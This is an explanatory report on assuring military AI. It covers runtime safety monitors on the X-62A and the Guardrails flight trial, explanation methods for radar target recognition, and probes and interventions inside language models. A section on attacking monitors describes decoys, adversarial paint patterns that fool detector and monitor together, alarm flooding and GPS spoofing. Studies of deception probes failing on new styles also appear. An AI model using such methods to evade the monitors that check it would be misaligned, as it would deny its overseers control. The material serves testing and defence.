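G means "at all times", the arrow means "if this, then that", and F[0, 0.5] means "at some moment within the next 0.5 seconds". The whole formula means that whenever the wall is 60 metres away or less, the brakes must be on within half a second.

Software can check the log against this formula. If the distance reaches 60 metres at 10.0 seconds, the truck has followed the rule if the brakes come on at 10.4 seconds, but broken it if they come on at 10.7.

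Writing the rule precisely also exposes a gap. A truck that tapped its brakes every half second and accelerated in between could satisfy the formula. A stricter version is

G ( d ≤ 60 → F[0, 0.5] ( b U v = 0 ) )

U means "until", so the brakes must now stay on until the speed v is zero. The Department of Defense refers its testers to R2U2, a tool that checks temporal-logic formulas while a system runs. Such a tool can report that a rule has been broken, but by then the truck may be too close to the wall to stop. The switching rule therefore has to act first, and the temporal-logic check produces evidence that it did.

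### Flight trials on the X-62A

The F-16 fighter already carries a system of this type, called automatic collision avoidance. When its computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it has saved a number of lives.

The main test aircraft for AI pilots is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school kept this system unchanged when it installed AI in late 2022. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but said every flight had been low risk. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the trips let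 its team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

Testers using this approach found some differences between the flights and the simulated results, but no major problems, according to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A in a dogfight against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour and the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI.

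Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips fired, so the account does not show whether the agents stayed within the limits by themselves. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the Department of Defense as saying the team had tested the agents' compliance with rules on collision avoidance and combat training "in advance of formal verification methods", so the evidence about the agents came from tests, not mathematical proof.

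A monitor can also gather evidence before anyone gives it control. Hobbs and colleagues describe Have Raider, an earlier project on the same aircraft, in which the airborne collision-avoidance system recorded when it would have acted but did not intervene. The safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. Testers could then study whether the system would have intervened too late or unnecessarily.

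The most detailed published trial tested a filter called Guardrails in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot, not an AI, tried to break limits on height, position and g-force.

Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now. The backup is a level turn of up to 180 degrees. From the predicted path the software calculates the smallest safety margin, h, and combines the two sets of commands:

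command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

If h is negative, the software treats it as zero. The parameter β controls how early the backup gains influence. With β = 1, a margin of 3 leaves the pilot with 95 percent of the control, a margin of 0.7 leaves about half, and a margin of zero leaves none. Suppose λ is 0.9, the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a forbidden area, and the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. The combined command is 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 10 = −5 degrees per second, so the aircraft rolls slowly away from the area.

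The recordings show the pilot's request, the command that Guardrails sent, the aircraft's measured response and the value of λ. An investigator can see when the software intervened and how strongly. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. While the pilot pushed against the limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. In another test, λ stayed close to 1 for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll across a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map.

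Guardrails never commanded less than 0.2 g or more than 4 g, but the measured g-force briefly went outside those limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues trace this to their simplified model, in which the aircraft responds to commands more smoothly than the real one does. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. They suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

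Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a success rate of 100 percent. That is reasonable for the height and geofence limits, but not for g-force if "success" means keeping the measured value within its stated range. Singletary runs a company that is turning this research into products, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Even if all 14 tests count as independent successes, the failure rate could be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The mathematical proof strengthens the case, but it applies to the simplified model.

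The proof covers almost any source of commands, human or AI. There is less evidence from AI controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School flew "enhanced safety rules" designed to keep autonomous vehicles within limits that users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The announcement does not report how often the rules intervened or whether the aircraft ever crossed a limit.

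A Navy test on 13 September 2025 examined how a monitor responds when it loses its own sensor. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes the test, which put an autonomous flight-termination unit on a crewed NASA aircraft. Such a unit normally ends the flight of a stray missile. It issued the correct termination commands when the aircraft crossed programmed boundaries. It also issued one after a simulated loss of satellite navigation, because it could no longer tell where the aircraft was. The commands could be recorded safely on a crewed aircraft, but the test did not show whether they would stop a real missile.

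### What an enforced limit proves

The X-62A recordings show only that, if the sensors were accurate, the aircraft stayed above the floor and outside the forbidden area on those flights. If an altimeter read 300 feet too high, the aircraft could fly 300 feet below the floor while its log showed full compliance.

Monitoring an aircraft's height and position does not show whether an AI has chosen the right target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), AI agents on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights, using live infrared data to follow a T-38 jet. If an agent had followed a different aircraft inside the permitted airspace, such a monitor would have recorded the same compliance.

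The method is hard to extend to identification. An altimeter measures height independently of the AI, but no equivalent instrument measures whether an object is a military vehicle. The army could use a second perception model as a monitor, perhaps with a radar instead of a camera. That model would make errors too, and nobody could verify it as thoroughly as a rule about height. Some of its errors would coincide with the first model's, for example if a net hid a truck from both.

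The Department of Defense also warns that safety boundaries with many dimensions are hard to define and to check in real time. A minimum height is a single number, but a rule such as "do not endanger civilians" has no obvious set of measurements, so engineers have to replace it with limits they can measure, such as a boundary around a town. The monitor can show that the drone did not cross that boundary, but someone still has to argue that this kept civilians safe.

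### How an enemy can attack a monitor

In the Guardrails trial, the hostile input came from the pilot, and the sensors worked normally. An enemy would probably attack the sensors or exploit the monitor's rules.

An unfamiliarity monitor is weak against anything built to look familiar. A good decoy resembles a real rocket launcher, so its features may be close to those of real launchers, and the monitor may not flag it. An attacker who obtained a copy of the vehicle detector could also search for a paint pattern that made the detector miss a truck while keeping the distance below the threshold. Testers should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the monitor works, and try to defeat the detector and the monitor together.

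The enemy might instead cause too many alarms, for example by spreading brightly coloured sheets across fields where it has no vehicles. Each sheet is unfamiliar, so the monitor is correct to flag it, but after a few hundred alarms the crews may raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

Satellite navigation is another weak point. The Navy's unit responded correctly when the signal disappeared, but a false signal is harder to deal with because the receiver still reports a position. If that position is inside the geofence when the drone is outside, the monitor will not intervene. In the reverse case, the monitor will trigger the backup, so an enemy can use the safety system to end the mission. A drone can compare the satellite position with an estimate from its own motion sensors, but that estimate becomes less accurate the longer the drone flies.

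The Department of Defense expects runtime assurance to improve security by verifying commands and countering corrupted code. The monitor must run separately from the software it checks, or an attacker could corrupt both at once. Even with a separate monitor, someone who knows an uncrewed truck's stopping rule could exploit it. If the truck brakes for any object within 60 metres, a few cardboard boxes on the road could stop a convoy. If it ignores small objects instead, it might drive over a mine.

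## What do explanations of image and sensor models add to test results?

Explanations can reveal that a perception model scores well for a reason that will not hold elsewhere, such as recognising the ground under a vehicle instead of the vehicle. A test misses this fault if its images contain the same incidental patterns as the training images. Researchers have found the fault repeatedly in radar target recognition, mostly by hiding or replacing parts of the image and counting the model's errors. No explanation method can show that a model is free of such faults.

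### Does assurance need explanations?

In paragraph 60 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that individual decisions may be impossible to explain and relies on tests instead: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing can establish the overall level of risk, which commanders can weigh against the benefit. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked.

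Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, want assessors to consider whether a system gives adequate reasons for its outputs before declaring it ready. They object that the nine-level scale the Pentagon uses to rate new technology does not explicitly account for transparency. A model could reach level 7 by working in an operational environment and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. But transparency is not one of the five criteria they propose, and their "justified confidence" criterion rests mainly on more extensive testing, which brings their position closer to that of paragraph 60.

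How much explanations add to test results depends largely on whether the test images are independent of the training images in features the model could wrongly rely on, such as background. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained on a hundred images of a tank on gravel and a hundred of a truck on a meadow. The network may learn to call any vehicle on gravel a tank. If the testers photograph each type of vehicle at the same site as in training, such a network will pass, and more images from those sites will increase the testers' confidence without revealing the error.

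The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A simpler explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. One design from her group classifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. In a vehicle recogniser built this way, a stored patch of bare gravel would show that the model was using the background as a shortcut. Later researchers found that patches such a network treats as similar may not look similar to a person, so these models need checking too.

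In addition to evidence of performance, paragraph 69 of the British directive requires an analysis of data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that may cause unintentional harm. The surrounding paragraphs are mainly about unfair treatment of people, but the wording of paragraph 69 would also cover a detector that mistakes farm machinery for military vehicles.

### Covering parts of an image

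A saliency map colours each part of an image according to how much it affects the model's output. The most direct way to make one is occlusion, in which testers cover part of the image and see how the output changes.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues first aligned the vehicles in their radar images to face the same way. They then blacked out an 11-by-11-pixel square in the top left corner of each image and ran a trained network on it, repeating this as they moved the square across the whole image in 5-pixel steps. A 128-by-128-pixel image takes 24 × 24 = 576 runs. Because the vehicles were aligned, they could map the share of images the network still classified correctly for each position of the square. For most of the tanks, accuracy fell furthest when the square covered the turret.

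The same method works on the combine harvester that the vehicle detector boxed with a score of 0.91. The scores below are invented.

| Part covered | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Cab and body | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Cutting head | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Parallel tracks in the stubble | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Hedge | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Open stubble | 0.92 | −0.01 |

Covering the tracks lowers the score below the display threshold of 0.5, so the box would disappear, whereas covering the machine itself would leave the box on the screen. The tracks therefore look like the main cause of this false alarm.

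Covering one part of an image at a time can miss causes when either one alone is enough to keep the score high. Suppose another frame has two sets of tracks and a score of 0.90. Covering either set alone lowers the score to 0.88, but covering both lowers it to 0.30. The map would show a drop of only 0.02 for each set. Belloni and colleagues suspected this kind of problem when their map for one truck showed no important area.

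The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be uncovered. If a set of tracks comes first, it raises the score by 0.58, and if it comes second, by 0.02. Its Shapley value is

(0.58 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.30

The two values add up to 0.60, the full difference between covering both sets and covering neither. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so testers usually divide the image into a few large regions or use an approximation.

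### Gradients and concepts

A gradient method covers nothing. For each pixel xᵢ it calculates how fast the score s would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

gᵢ = ∂s/∂xᵢ

The software gets all these values from one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is much quicker than 576 runs. But a gradient describes only small changes. If the tracks have already pushed the score close to its maximum, making them slightly fainter may have no effect, so the gradient is near zero even though removing them would change the result.

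Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works with the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a set of grids A₁, A₂ and so on. Each grid records where some learned pattern appears in the image. The software averages the gradients of the score over each grid to get a weight, αₖ, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

MathWorks, which sells an implementation, suggests using it to check that a network focuses on the right parts of the data. The map may be too coarse for that. In many common networks, each cell of the last grid corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel area of the image. A truck 15 pixels long is smaller than one cell, so the map could not separate the truck from the ground beside it.

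Concept-based methods explain a model in terms of ideas that people choose, and over many images instead of one. In the best-known version, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, the army would:

1. collect images with parallel tracks and random images without them;
2. run both sets through the detector and record its internal activations;
3. train a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two sets apart from those activations, which gives a direction v that stands for "tracks";
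4. calculate, for each image in a test set, whether a small step along v would raise the vehicle score.

If the score would rise in 88 of 100 images of harvesters, the result is 0.88. The army would repeat the procedure with random sets of images in place of those showing tracks, because an arbitrary direction can also give a high figure. A saliency map can show that a patch of ground matters, but not whether its colour, its texture or the tracks are responsible. The concept method can separate these, but only for concepts that someone has thought to test. Researchers also use probes on language models, whose internal states raise further problems.

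### What radar recognition networks learned

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected as an aircraft moves, and works at night and through cloud. US defence agencies released MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, in the late 1990s, and researchers have tested vehicle recognition on it ever since. The radar looked down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. Modern networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99 percent of the test images.

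The images of each vehicle type often show the same stretch of ground in both the training and test sets, so echoes from the ground, which radar engineers call clutter, can identify the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces warnings about this shared ground to 2004.

Belloni and colleagues hid whole regions of images from a network that classified 98 percent of complete images correctly. Accuracy fell to 33 percent when they blacked out the clutter and to 27 percent when they blacked out the vehicle. The results differed widely between vehicles. The network recognised the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, in 70 percent of images that showed only clutter, but in 5 percent of those that showed only the vehicle and its shadow. For the D7 bulldozer, the corresponding figures were 0 and 87 percent.

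*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used Shapley values to measure how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter each contributed to a network's output. Across eight networks with test accuracies of 93 to 98 percent, clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution. Choosing the network with the highest test accuracy would have meant choosing the one that relied most on clutter.

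Li and colleagues also found part of the cause. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differed between vehicle types but, for each type, was almost the same in training and test images. When they varied the brightness of the ground at random, the ground's contribution fell, although the larger networks still used its texture.

Shaya tested how much information the background offers by training new networks on images with parts missing. When the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image were set to zero, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide, a network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Networks trained on the vehicle alone reached 98.5 percent, so the background was informative but not needed for high accuracy. Because these networks never saw the missing parts in training, the results do not show what a network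 trained on whole images uses.

The same study covers ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. The networks were trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes (%) | Accuracy in new scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
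| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |

Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the background was causing some of the network's errors there. But the network that saw only the vehicle still lost 64 points when the scene changed. Most of the drop therefore has some other cause, and a model without the background shortcut would still be wrong more than two-thirds of the time in new scenes.

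Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 such images, matched the ordinary network's 99.1 percent accuracy on complete MSTAR images but scored higher than that network when the vehicle was removed, at 79.2 percent. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned to represent terrain well during pretraining, but did not test this.

### Changing the background

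Peng and colleagues replaced the clutter in MSTAR test images with other ground that the same radar had recorded. Six networks trained in the usual way lost between 47.6 and 72.7 percentage points of accuracy. Peng and colleagues then retrained the networks on copies of the images with blank or random backgrounds, and penalised them when their internal features changed with the background. The retrained networks lost less than 5 points when the clutter was replaced.

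For one of the six, ResNet18, the original version scored 98.4 percent on the standard test and the retrained version scored 97.1 percent. When the clutter was replaced, the original scored about 42 percent and the retrained version about 96 percent. The version that failed when the clutter changed had therefore scored higher on the standard test. This is good evidence against relying on a performance figure without asking how similar the test and training images are. It also shows that a better performance test can expose the fault without a saliency map, which partly supports paragraph 60.

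The repair had limits. When the team brightened the clutter by 3 decibels relative to the vehicle, three of the retrained networks lost 17 to 22 points. The team had cut and pasted the backgrounds, so the experiment is weaker evidence about new terrain than a flight over it would be.

### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what caused the output. The radar studies show why faithfulness needs testing. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applied those three explanation methods to a network trained on MSTAR and concluded that clutter "plays no role". But Shaya cites a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing, also using Grad-CAM, found that a network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Networks differ, so both findings might be correct. Still, a heat map is weak evidence that clutter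 plays no role, especially when every network that Li and colleagues measured used clutter to some extent.

In a deletion test, testers cover the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and check whether this changes the output more than covering random parts does. Suppose covering the top-ranked tenth of the harvester frame lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.35, while covering a random tenth lowers it to 0.88 on average. This would show that the map highlights parts of the image that affect the detector's score.

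The result of a deletion test depends on what testers put in place of the deleted part. One of the networks that Peng and colleagues tested lost 55.5 points when they replaced the clutter with blank space, 47.6 with real ground and 27.7 with random noise. A large black area is unlike anything in the training images, so its unfamiliarity may cause part of the drop. A network's default answer can have the opposite effect and make the deleted part seem less important than it is. The network that Belloni's team studied identified the ZIL truck in 97 percent of images that showed only clutter, perhaps just because it chose "ZIL" whenever it was unsure. Testers should repeat a deletion test with several fills and trust the result only if the fills give similar results.

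Another check replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. This removes what the model has learned, so a faithful explanation should change. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in 2018, randomising the layers nearest the output first. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, a method that produces sharp outlines, barely changed when the upper layers were random, so they depended more on edges in the picture than on what the model had learned. Peng's team used guided backpropagation to illustrate which parts of an image influenced their networks, but their accuracy figures do not depend on those illustrations.

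Passing the test does not prove that a map is faithful, because Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can pass it easily. In 2022, Adebayo and a different group of colleagues trained models to depend on known false cues and checked whether explanations would reveal them. The explanation methods, which included saliency maps and concept-based methods, were ineffective when the user did not know what cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes pointed to false cues that a model did not use.

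### DARPA's programme and the test toolkits

DARPA ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. It paid research teams to build models that could explain themselves without losing accuracy, and to test the explanations on users. Its organisers reported afterwards that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. (Explanations can also lead operators to rely on a system too much.)

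The programme has ended, but some of its software has passed into defence testing. The company Kitware developed XAITK-Saliency, an open-source tool that makes saliency maps for image classifiers and object detectors. The Pentagon's chief AI office later included it in its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of tools for testing AI models. In 2025, Browne and Bailey described the test infrastructure as a current investment. Several of XAITK-Saliency's methods use occlusion and need only a model's inputs and outputs, so testers could apply them to a vendor's closed software.

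*Exploring SAR ATR with Neural Networks*, by Melzer, Severa and Vineyard at Sandia National Laboratories, also applied several saliency methods to radar target recognition. These tools make it easier for a programme to evaluate interpretability, as the US manual requires. The manual does not require any of them, and heat maps alone would not show how well people can interpret the model.

### How to word the claims

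Explanations are best at supporting the claim that a model uses a particular shortcut, because further tests can confirm it. The harvester map suggests that tracks in stubble cause false alarms. The army could test this by flying over 200 empty fields with such tracks and 200 without. If the detector draws boxes in 30 of the fields with tracks and 4 of those without, the false-alarm rates are 15 and 2 percent, and the claim no longer depends on the map. The fields should be otherwise similar, or something else, such as the colour of the crop, might explain the difference.

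Explanations can also help locate a fault. If a map shows that the detector responds to the hedge beside a netted truck rather than to the truck, engineers know which experiment to try next.

A model that relies on a shortcut may still be acceptable. Tracks do lead to vehicles, and an analyst might use them too. But the case needs to state where the cue fails and who could exploit it, since an enemy who learns that the model relies on tracks could drive a tractor across empty fields to make it report vehicles that aren't there.

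Explanations cannot establish that a model uses no shortcuts, partly because some shortcuts have no location in the image. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks trained on 30 vehicle types seen at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on 10 types seen only at 15. At 60 degrees, they assigned 89.5 percent of the images of those 10 types to one of the other 30, compared with 75 percent for random guessing. They had apparently learned to associate the steep view with the 30 types they had seen from that angle. This would be hard to show with a saliency map, because the angle affects the whole image.

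*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* separates mechanistic evidence, about how a model works inside, from empirical evidence such as test results. An assurance case should keep the two apart in its wording as well. "Saliency maps confirm that the detector recognises vehicles by their shape" claims too much. The army could instead write:

- **Fault found:** "In version 3.2, covering tracks in stubble removed the box in 41 of 60 false alarms. In a separate trial, the detector drew boxes in 15 percent of empty fields with tracks and 2 percent of those without. Crews must not rely on it over harvested fields until a retrained version passes the same trial."
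- **Search without a find:** "Testers replaced the background in 500 images with ground from four other regions. The hit rate fell by no more than 2 points. They did not test for reliance on shadows, viewing angle or image quality."

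## What can be learned from inside a language model?

Engineers who can read a language model's internal numbers can train a probe to detect a chosen property, such as whether a statement lacks support. They can also alter those numbers and see how the output changes. This gives stronger evidence because it tests whether the numbers affect the output. Probes are often almost perfect on text like their training examples and much worse on other text. A model's written account of its own reasoning is separate evidence and often omits things that influenced the answer.

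The second invented example is a staff assistant, a language model that a brigade headquarters uses to write intelligence summaries from patrol reports, drone logs and intercepted messages. The assistant should flag any statement that these sources do not support. Suppose the reports mention two trucks near a bridge, and the draft summary says that the enemy is preparing to cross. If the assistant does not flag this, a commander might move troops because of a guess.

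### How a probe reads activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. Each layer adjusts the list using the text so far. These lists are the model's activations. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and uses 5,376 numbers per token, so it produces about 333,000 numbers for every token it reads or writes. Few of these numbers stand for a single idea that a person could name.

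A linear probe turns one of these lists into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose h has only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.5, and the probe has learned w = (3, −2) and b = −0.4. The sum is 2.4 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.0, and the score is 0.73.

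To train the probe, analysts label a few thousand of the assistant's sentences as unsupported (y = 1) or supported (y = 0). Engineers run the sentences through the model and save the activations. Software then adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the probe's score. For the score of 0.73, this penalty is 0.31 if the sentence really is unsupported and 1.31 if it is supported. The language model itself does not change. Engineers use a second set of labelled sentences to choose the layer and the alarm threshold, and a third set, which they have not touched before, to measure accuracy.

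### Probes in a commercial service

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of probes in production. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and chose each probe's threshold by weighting its errors. A false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. A headquarters would probably choose different weights, since missing an unsupported statement could be worse than checking a sound one.

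The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe the team selected for further study, and a language model that reads each prompt and gives a verdict.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short prompts (%) | Missed attacks, short prompts (%) | Missed attacks, long prompts (%) | Missed attacks, conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
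| Selected probe | 0.7 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. If 30 tokens in a 30,000-token staff document make an unsupported claim, and those tokens score 8 before the sigmoid while the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for a document with no such claim. The selected probe instead scores short windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which here would be 8. Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in long documents, because they contain more harmless passages that might score highly. One design that took the highest-scoring tokens gave false alarms on 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

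One of the probes tested by Kramár and colleagues appears comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They write that the probe outperformed every language model, but their full results give Flash the lowest weighted error, at 2.04 percent, compared with 2.50 percent for the probe. Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the main model has already computed the activations. Using the probe first and sending only uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

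These results informed the probes that Google deployed, but they come from test sets and don't show how often the probes are right in live use. They also concern text users send, but a probe for the staff assistant would have to classify text the model writes.

### How probes perform on changed inputs

Several studies from 2026 tested probes on text unlike their training examples. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to tell whether a Gemma 3 model had been told to answer honestly or to lie. On ordinary answers, the probes achieved an AUROC of at least 0.998, meaning they almost always scored a deceptive answer higher than an honest one. When the model answered in other styles, such as formal academic prose or pirate slang, the probe for the largest model did no better than chance. Adding four styles to the training data raised its average AUROC to 0.983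 on four other styles that were not in that data.

Different kinds of deception also left different patterns, a second problem that varied training data did not solve. For the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs. This means that in most pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive.

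The closest evidence for the staff assistant concerns probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 of them for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Their main measure is how well a probe separates good answers from bad ones, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is no better than chance. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best probes scored 0.63 on familiar data and 0.32 when trained only on one dataset from a different task. A much simpler method, which uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer, scored 0.57 without training.

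Results were worse for longer texts, which included news summaries. The same probe scored 0.32 on familiar data but only 0.03 when trained on several other datasets instead. The simple method also failed on these texts, scoring −0.01. When Stacey and colleagues used a language model to judge correctness, the probe's score on unfamiliar long texts rose to 0.14, which is still low. An intelligence summary is a long text, so a probe trained on published news would be a poor basis for a claim about it.

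Some probes still work on text that differs from their training data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for binding errors, in which a model attaches a fact to the wrong entity. A staff assistant would make such an error if it attributed one battalion's orders to another. Without retraining, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, on all six models tested, when the researchers introduced new names, new filler text or more distracting material. Each test changed only one of these, whereas a new theatre of war would change all three.

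*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the failures. Probes tend to rely on surface features of their training texts, although the activations also contain more general patterns. When a language model picked out the patterns that looked general, a new probe using only those patterns closed 78 percent of the gap to the best achievable result on one dataset, but only 25 percent on another. An army could not know beforehand which dataset its own reports would resemble.

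### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder is meant to show what else the activations contain, by splitting them into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. In its basic form it is a small network with two steps:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first step turns the activations h into a much longer list of features, f. The second tries to rebuild the activations from those features. Training reduces

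‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding h, and the second is a penalty for using many features. A larger λ means fewer active features and a less accurate copy of h. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 are active for a typical token.

Engineers then collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and usually ask another language model to describe what the texts have in common. The description is a guess, so a feature labelled "uncertain sources" might respond only to the word "reportedly".

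In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether these features make better probes. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a front-page headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data. They first chose among five standard methods, then repeated the process with probes built on autoencoder features as an additional option. The new probes did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but average accuracy on the test data fell slightly when they were included.

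The features did not help when there were few training examples, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with changed inputs, such as text in another language, ordinary probes usually did better than probes that used the features, partly because the latter relied on some irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room", for example, used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one that seemed to respond to scientific equipment. Being able to see such faults is useful to an investigator, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal many of them.

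The army should therefore start with an ordinary probe when it has labels for a known property. An autoencoder makes more sense when nobody knows what to look for, as in an audit.

### Testing causes by changing an internal state

A probe shows that a pattern in the activations occurs together with a property. The model may not use that pattern, or the pattern may reflect another difference between the two groups of texts. In Kumar's data, the model had answered correctly in 29 to 41 percent of the cases labelled deceptive, despite the instruction to lie. The probe scored these cases almost exactly like the real lies, so it could have been detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

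The staff assistant's probe could fail in a similar way. If unsupported sentences often contain "probably", the probe may learn to detect cautious wording. It would then miss an invented claim that is stated confidently, which is the more dangerous error.

A causal intervention keeps the prompt fixed and changes h. If v is a direction in the activations with length 1, engineers can strengthen or remove it:

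strengthen: h′ = h + αv

remove: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Engineers can remove the direction a probe uses from the model's activations. For example, removing the direction v = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Suppose the assistant flags 70 of 100 unsupported sentences before the removal and only 15 after it. The text is the same in both runs, so a difference in wording can't explain the drop. The direction, or something else the removal disturbed, affects the flags.

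Engineers should also remove random directions of the same size to separate these two possibilities, since any large disturbance might stop the assistant from flagging things. If removing the original direction has no effect, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which combines reading and changing internal states. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The researchers calculated how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

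J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Applying J to an activation and then running the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high on the list before the model answered. They then swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model answered "rugby". Across fourteen categories, these swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

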